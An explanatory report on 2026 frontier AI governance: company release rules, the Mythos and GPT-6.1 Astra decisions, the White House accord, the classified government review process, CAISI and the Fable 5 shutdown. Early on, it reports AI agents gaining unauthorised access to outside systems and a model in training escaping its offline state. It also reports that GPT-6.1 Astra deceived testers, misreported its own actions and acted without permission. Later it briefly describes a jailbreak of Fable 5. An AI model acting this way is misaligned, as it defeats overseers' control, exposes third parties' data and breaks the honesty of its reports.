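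Several incidents in 2026 showed that people outside the company can be harmed too. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing internally gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On September 20, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to be offline exploited a weakness in the internet's address system and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that an experimental OpenAI model also got into an Australian health system's database. Patients could have records in such a database without ever having used an OpenAI product.

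Both companies now apply some of their rules before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before employees may use a model for practical work and another before customers get it. OpenAI says it should train frontier models without live internet access and says it monitors every internal deployment where a model can use tools.

Anthropic covers an unreleased model in its Risk Reports if it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that it uses for large-scale research without human direction automatically meets this condition. If Anthropic determines that a model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so if it takes longer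 to decide, the analysis comes out later and the public has no way of knowing about the delay.

### Anthropic's limits on Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers with the same tool could have broken into hospitals and banks before anyone repaired their systems. Anthropic therefore gave access to about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. These organisations were to find and fix flaws before similarly capable models became widespread.

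Anthropic's thresholds did not require this decision, since none of them covers cyber attacks. Its executives relied on their own judgment for one of the company's most consequential release decisions. They probably chose well, because a rural hospital with few people who could have used Mythos still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows.

The hospital had no part in choosing the partners, however, and none of the founding partners Anthropic named was a hospital or a patients' group. Organisations left off the list had to wait for others to fix their software and hope that nobody with access would misuse the model. In Pozen's terms the secret was fairly shallow, because Anthropic published a long account of its tests, which told outsiders that the model existed and roughly what it could do. They did not know where most of the flaws were, and there was good reason to keep that secret until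 software makers had repaired them.

### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On September 28 the company said it would not. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes given false accounts of what it had or had not done. It had also carried on with tasks without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe.

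Some of this came with the new model's greater persistence on difficult tasks, which is useful unless the model persists with something nobody authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell what standard the model had to meet. Jain named the areas in which it fell short, but neither NPR nor Mint reported any scores or a pass mark. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how narrowly other models passed. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cyber attacks. Mint reports that OpenAI confirmed this on September 3 for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that it did release.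 OpenAI's rules allow the release of such a model if the company's leadership decides that the safeguards are good enough.

The shelving is still fairly good evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But the circumstances were unusual, and OpenAI might have decided differently at another time. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

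### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to the largest developers. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to meet those duties. All three laws require developers to disclose some information to the public and more to officials.

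| | Public | Officials, in confidence | What the company may keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company's safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Trade secrets, and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
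| New York | Much the same as in California | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| European Union | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Commercially sensitive details, and anything that would weaken the safeguards |

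A company that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, but only someone with access to the original can judge whether the company had a good reason. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This is a small sum for a large developer, which the law defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

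In California, a company's main duty to report publicly on a model begins when it deploys the model, which includes giving it to outside organisations to use. A restricted release like that of Mythos would therefore require a report, but shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would not, because the model never went to customers. The European duty to report on a model likewise applies when the company puts it on the market. Under these laws, OpenAI could have dropped the model without telling the public. California's officials might have learned something from the summaries on internal use, but the state's public records law exempts those from release.

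Discovering that a model has a dangerous capability does not normally count as an "incident". California's definition mostly covers events that have already caused death or injury, although it also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test. If a laboratory test shows that a model could break a hospital's encryption, the company may have to describe the ability when it releases the model, but it does not have to warn the hospital as soon as it finds out.

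In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress build on state laws. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) calls the proposal "reverse federalism" because it would write recent and pending state rules into federal law.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Its title uses the term "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered the government that day to stop saying "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text, in which each company commits itself to four layers of control:

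- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal and external checkers and makes sure the company acts on them.

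Because the controls begin during training, the accord covers models that the public has never heard of. This improves on laws that require public reports only when a model is released. The four layers neither set a level of danger at which a company must stop nor require a report to the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The companies are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

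Officials met the signatories again on December 3 to set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist.

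Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord might still have some legal effect, because a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord could be charged with deception. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The signatories also accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

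### Whom auditors and board committees answer to

Under the accord, the external auditor reports to a board committee of the company that hired it. An auditor who finds serious faults may lose the next contract, and the public might never learn why. Financial auditors face a similar temptation to overlook faults, but for companies listed in the United States, a public oversight body inspects the auditors, and investors can read their opinion on the accounts. The accord provides for neither public inspection of auditors nor a published audit opinion.

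An "independent" director is usually someone who does not work for the company or do significant business with it. Such a director may worry less than the chief executive about a delayed launch, but ordinarily still owes a duty to the company and its shareholders, not to patients whose records the company puts at risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have departed from the ordinary model. OpenAI's safety committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity. Anthropic designed its trust to be run by people with no financial stake in the company. The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Trustees and foundation directors may well act in the public's interest, but the public did not choose them and cannot remove them.

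Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter than the accord's. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see almost everything, and they publish their disagreements along with their opinion of the redactions. But Anthropic promises such a review only when a report both covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The trust can ask for a review in other cases, but that review may be private.

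### The companies' case and AI Now's objection

The companies' best argument for making these decisions themselves is that they know the models best and can change course quickly. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a legislature would find that even harder. The companies also do not want to wait for governments that may not act. OpenAI says that it will develop voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support".

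Neither company defends private control as permanent. Anthropic's policy says that in the best system, third parties would decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI thinks society should set these limits but leaves open who would enforce them and what part governments would play.

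Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to relying on the companies' word at all. Responding to Pentagon contracts under which AI companies would forecast the risks of their own future products, Khlaaf called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said that letting the companies settle questions of life and death is a "subversion of democratic processes." Khlaaf thinks the public would do better to rely on independent assessments.

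Self-reporting has some value. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which could have made the model look safer than it was. But Anthropic itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. More recently, OpenAI has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' scores. InfoCom notes that the scores come from the company's internal code, so nobody else can check them.

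Independent assessors would need access to unreleased models and staff who understand them. The companies control the models and employ many of those people, so Khlaaf's alternative would take time to build and would depend on the companies' cooperation unless a law compelled it. The companies' argument about competition supports such a law. If competition keeps a careful developer from stopping while its rivals carry on, a rule that binds all of them would let it stop without falling behind.

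## How the US government reviews models before release

The US government reviews AI models before release under a voluntary arrangement set out in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. No federal law requires a company to show the government a model before releasing it. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the order to Mythos and a similar OpenAI model. The administration had considered stricter terms. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May gave the government 90 days with each model instead of 30.

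An executive order instructs federal agencies. It cannot by itself impose new duties on a private company, and a later president can revoke it. In January 2025, for example, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House order covers testing new models. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to produce a method for measuring models and a framework under which companies could submit them.

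Clause (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess advanced cyber capabilities, and for a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as breaking into a copy of a company's network, on which testers score different models. Because the process measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

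The clause ends by assigning "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and readers disagree about what that means. According to Mondaq's analysis, the director decides which models pass the threshold. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, interpreted it as the power to decide when to share the assessments (Budd, 2026). The wording could also mean that the director sets the threshold. The director must consult several officials but does not have to follow their advice.

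Clause (b) tells agencies to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. It has three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can together select the trusted partners that will have early access.

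The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release, as news reports often suggest. If a company plans to give partners a model on October 31, the government can have it from October 1 at the earliest. The public release might follow a week or a year later, or never happen. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offers two days is still within the framework. If officials find something alarming, Section 3 gives them no power to extend the period or stop the release, and doesn't require them to warn anyone.

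Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use are especially important because the NSA both protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both jobs. If the agency finds a flaw in hospital software during its 30 days of access, it could tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for spying. If the framework limits that choice, the public cannot read the limits.

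Under clause (c), the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a company can release a covered model without telling the government first. Mondaq's analysis nevertheless predicts that participation will be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks scrutiny from security officials and damage to its reputation. The government also has powers outside the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

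Under a later section, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. So a hospital that the government leaves off the list of trusted partners cannot sue under the order, and neither can a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned that a dangerous model could escape useful review if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the danger. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal computer systems would make those systems a target.

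### Who takes part

| Part in the process | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and the framework | The Treasury; the NSA, for the Department of War (formerly Defense); and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for Homeland Security |
| Advise on both | The National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff; the President's assistant for science and technology; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for the Commerce Department |
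| Make the determination in clause (a) | The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War |
| Help to design the framework and select partners | AI developers |
| No assigned part in section 3 | Congress, the states, the health department, privacy officials, patients' and consumers' groups, foreign governments |

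NIST houses CAISI, the government's civilian centre for testing AI models. It advises on the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult it on the determination. The staff with the most experience of testing unreleased models therefore have no guaranteed say in that decision.

The agencies can bring in others "as appropriate", so officials could ask the health department about hospitals. Those already involved may also consider the patient whose psychiatric notes were stolen. CISA works with operators of essential services, and the Treasury is familiar with the banks. But the only participants the order requires are companies building the models and officials who answer to the President.

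### What is classified and what is merely unpublished

The order classifies the benchmarking process. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is also classified, though the order's wording is less clear on this. The order does not classify the framework or require officials to publish it.

On August 3 a White House official confirmed to Axios that officials had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents, say who had seen it or give a starting date. The order outlines what the framework should contain: how a developer asks for a determination, the terms on which the government gets access, and how the two sides choose partners. Companies need these details to take part, and outsiders need them to judge whether the process is fair.

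The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. The only official reason on record, which explains little, is an official's earlier remark to Axios that some things are unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". When Axios asked again, the White House declined to comment. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether officials were worried about national security, did not want outside researchers to comment, or had some other motive.

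The framework is unpublished but not classified, so the White House could release it without declassifying it first. If a few passages describe the classified benchmark, officials could remove those and release the rest.

### Who saw the framework

Three of the companies under review, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helped shape the review's terms by commenting on a draft before the deadline. The order permits this, because it tells agencies to design the framework with developers. The White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

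On August 4, officials went through the framework with industry staff. Forlini reports that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended. A month later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that only a few people had seen the framework and that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source AI companies from its conversations. Both accounts can be true if a few small companies were included and most were not, but neither names the small companies, so it is hard to say how open the meetings were.

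Neither account mentions a hospital, a community bank, an academic researcher or a member of Congress at the August meeting. Allied governments may have been left out too. Axios could not find out whether any would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not reply.

On September 9, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. Its signatories, who seldom agree, included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but said it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the framework under freedom of information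 law. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on September 10, and it appears to have remained so in early December.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

Before the order, the government's main tester of unreleased models was a civilian body that could publish its findings. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in Trump's second term. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's instruction to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

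CAISI has relied on agreements with developers from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to promise it access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could measure capabilities that safeguards might hide. Staff from other agencies could take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

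A month later, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the June order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. White House officials also told the centre to take down the May announcement. The story relied on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the instruction as a move by Cairncross and his allies to gain control over testing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was among the companies urging the administration to preserve the centre.

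The centre still published some assessments. On July 17, NIST (2026) released one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Six days later, NIST released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the centre wrote with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. In one test, Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, tried to take over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

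The Kimi K3 assessment is useful evidence about what officials can safely publish. It reported what the testers measured and how dangerous the model was without explaining how to break into anything, and it gave average scores for American models too. But the centre based part of the assessment on a public benchmark, so it doesn't show that the NSA could publish its own tests. Both July assessments were of Chinese models, so people whose hospital faces attacks using an American model learned much less about that model from their own government.

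The centre also still issues guidance. In early December, NIST listed a document on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using a model. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027, but not on the rules under which the government reviews a particular model.

Members of Congress from both parties questioned the new arrangement. In the letter of June 26, Budd welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, since other researchers build on it. In a letter of August 3, five Democrats asked for answers within 30 days on nine subjects, including which officials decide, what public standards they use, whether independent experts can take part in benchmarking, and how a company can rebut a finding or appeal (U.S.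 Senate, 2026). They asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, which would have made the rules public while keeping sensitive details secret, much as the 28 organisations later proposed.

Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify blocking the centre's reports. Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed it to study them in its own AI plan. National security seems a weak explanation for that omission, because a report that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party claims would not help anyone build a weapon.

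The letter also objected to the turnover among the centre's directors. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. The head of NIST then took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The official reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).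 Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, while others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money.

CAISI could use both. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year federal loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the public can't credit or check that work.

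NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical dangers, while the order puts the classified cyber benchmark under the security agencies. No law requires the government or developers to act on the centre's findings. A bill before the House in the summer would have written the centre's duties into law and authorised up to $20 million.

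### Who can repair first

Early access gives trusted partners a head start, like the one Anthropic's partners had with Mythos. Everyone else may not get the model until attackers do.

How much this hurts outsiders depends on who the partners are. Repairs to an operating system also protect a rural hospital that runs it, while a large bank's repairs to its internal systems protect mainly the bank. The hospital may also use appointment software from a small supplier that is not a partner, or an old scanner whose maker no longer updates it, and then nobody with early access will be looking for the flaws that matter to its patients. An update can also increase the risk to organisations that are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixed.

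The order offers some help to those outside the group, including help with cybersecurity tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where government and industry are to find and confirm flaws and decide which to fix first. A good clearinghouse could help a hospital with few technicians more than being a trusted partner would. But the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

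The order's only public guidance on selecting partners is that they should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. There are no published criteria, no application form and no right to reasons for a rejection, so a hospital network that thinks it qualifies would need to know someone at the developer or in the government. Large companies are more likely to have such contacts, so they may have an advantage even if nobody intends to favour them.

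One sensible reason to keep the group small is that each new partner gives thieves another place to steal access from. A published list of partners would also help thieves choose targets. But Anthropic named its founding partners for Mythos, so naming partners cannot always be too dangerous. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would be less risky than naming them. Officials could say, for instance, that they give priority to software that many hospitals depend on and to organisations that can keep the model secure.

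### Protection of methods or unchecked discretion

On a favourable reading, the secrecy stops developers from training models specifically to pass the test and foreign governments from learning what the NSA worries about. Companies may also share unreleased models more readily if they trust officials to keep quiet, which matters because the scheme is voluntary. The framework was new in August, and officials may have wanted to fix its faults before defending it in public. These reasons explain the classified benchmark well but the unpublished framework only in part. Officials have already shown the framework to a number of companies, and they have given no public security reason for withholding it from everyone else.

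On the other reading, officials have kept their discretion, and the largest companies benefit. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, stresses that only the big companies have read the rules. A company that knows the procedure can plan a launch around the 30 days, while one that does not may delay unnecessarily or find out late that officials expected to see its model. The 28 organisations added that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry comes to steer its regulator.

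This charge is plausible but unproven. The review mainly affects companies with the most capable models. Most of these companies are large, and the review may be as much a burden to them as a privilege. A small developer whose models cannot do advanced hacking has nothing to submit. The disadvantage is most serious for a developer whose model may be close to the threshold, especially one that plans to publish the model as downloadable files.

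Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the review with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and savers need to know that banks must meet strong standards. American bank regulators publish the rules that every bank must follow but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run. The comparison supports publishing the framework while keeping the benchmark's tasks and some of the results secret, which is less secrecy than the White House has chosen.

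Unpublished rules also make it hard to detect unfair treatment of a particular company. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in June that the government's role in choosing partners could let officials use the process against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the label. If officials now rejected a partner that Anthropic proposed, outsiders could not tell without the criteria whether the officials had a good security reason or were retaliating.

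## The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the voluntary framework, the US government restricted two of the most capable American models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut down both for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations because officials had asked it to.

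### How Fable 5 went offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that defend important software.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials reportedly encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that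 at least five other companies also called officials, but doesn't name the companies.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

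The government did not publish the order, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report, says the order barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the danger.

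The order barred foreigners, but not Americans, from using the models. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the bar covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used the bar on foreigners to block the model for Americans too. That is plausible, since by the official's own account they had first tried to get the model withdrawn altogether.

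### The evidence against Fable 5

Anthropic describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report.

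David Sacks, who advises the administration, described a much worse problem, claiming that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the finding, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough for the government to test. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the jailbreak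 alone hardly explains the order.

Another possible explanation is that officials were worried about which partners had access to Mythos. The administration had approved 111 organisations to receive it, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This explanation fits the letter's concern about foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does, though a source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked.

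Some observers suspected that the order was punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. A federal judge had already found the department's earlier "supply chain risk" label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Both hostility and a real security concern may have motivated the order, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

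### How the shutdown ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. A June 30 letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Most foreign organisations due to receive Mythos 5 still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

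Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic does not say which of these steps the government demanded.

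### What officials asked of OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. The source said officials acted because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

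OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, confirms that the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and says it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It also says the strongest version, Sol, had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack without help. Under OpenAI's own rules, the model was below the Critical level for cyber attacks.

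OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Its announcement does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them made hospital software. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved each one. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company explained that it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. The criteria for that feedback and the number of names officials turned down, if any, are not public.

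CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the government had told the company it could go ahead. OpenAI announced that night that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began.

### Who gained and who lost

| Group | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| People whose hospital or bank an attacker might target | Some protection if the jailbreak was dangerous; very little if weaker models could do the same | Extra testing before attackers could try the model |
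| Organisations the government approved | Got Mythos 5 from June 26 | Had the model 13 days before the public |
| Other American customers | Lost Fable 5 until July 1, though the order did not bar them | Waited until July 9 |
| Foreign customers | Lost Fable 5 until July 1; many prospective Mythos partners waited longer | Waited until July 9, unless they were among the unnamed partners |
| The developer's foreign staff | Could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence until June 26, or Fable 5 until June 30 | No reported restriction |

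Customers lost some protection too. A small company that writes appointment software for clinics, for example, might have been using Fable 5 to find mistakes in its code, and would have lost the tool within hours on June 12. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. But a patient whose records are in that software might gladly accept a few weeks' delay to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals. Nobody consulted patients, who could not have given a useful answer without knowing how serious the jailbreak was.

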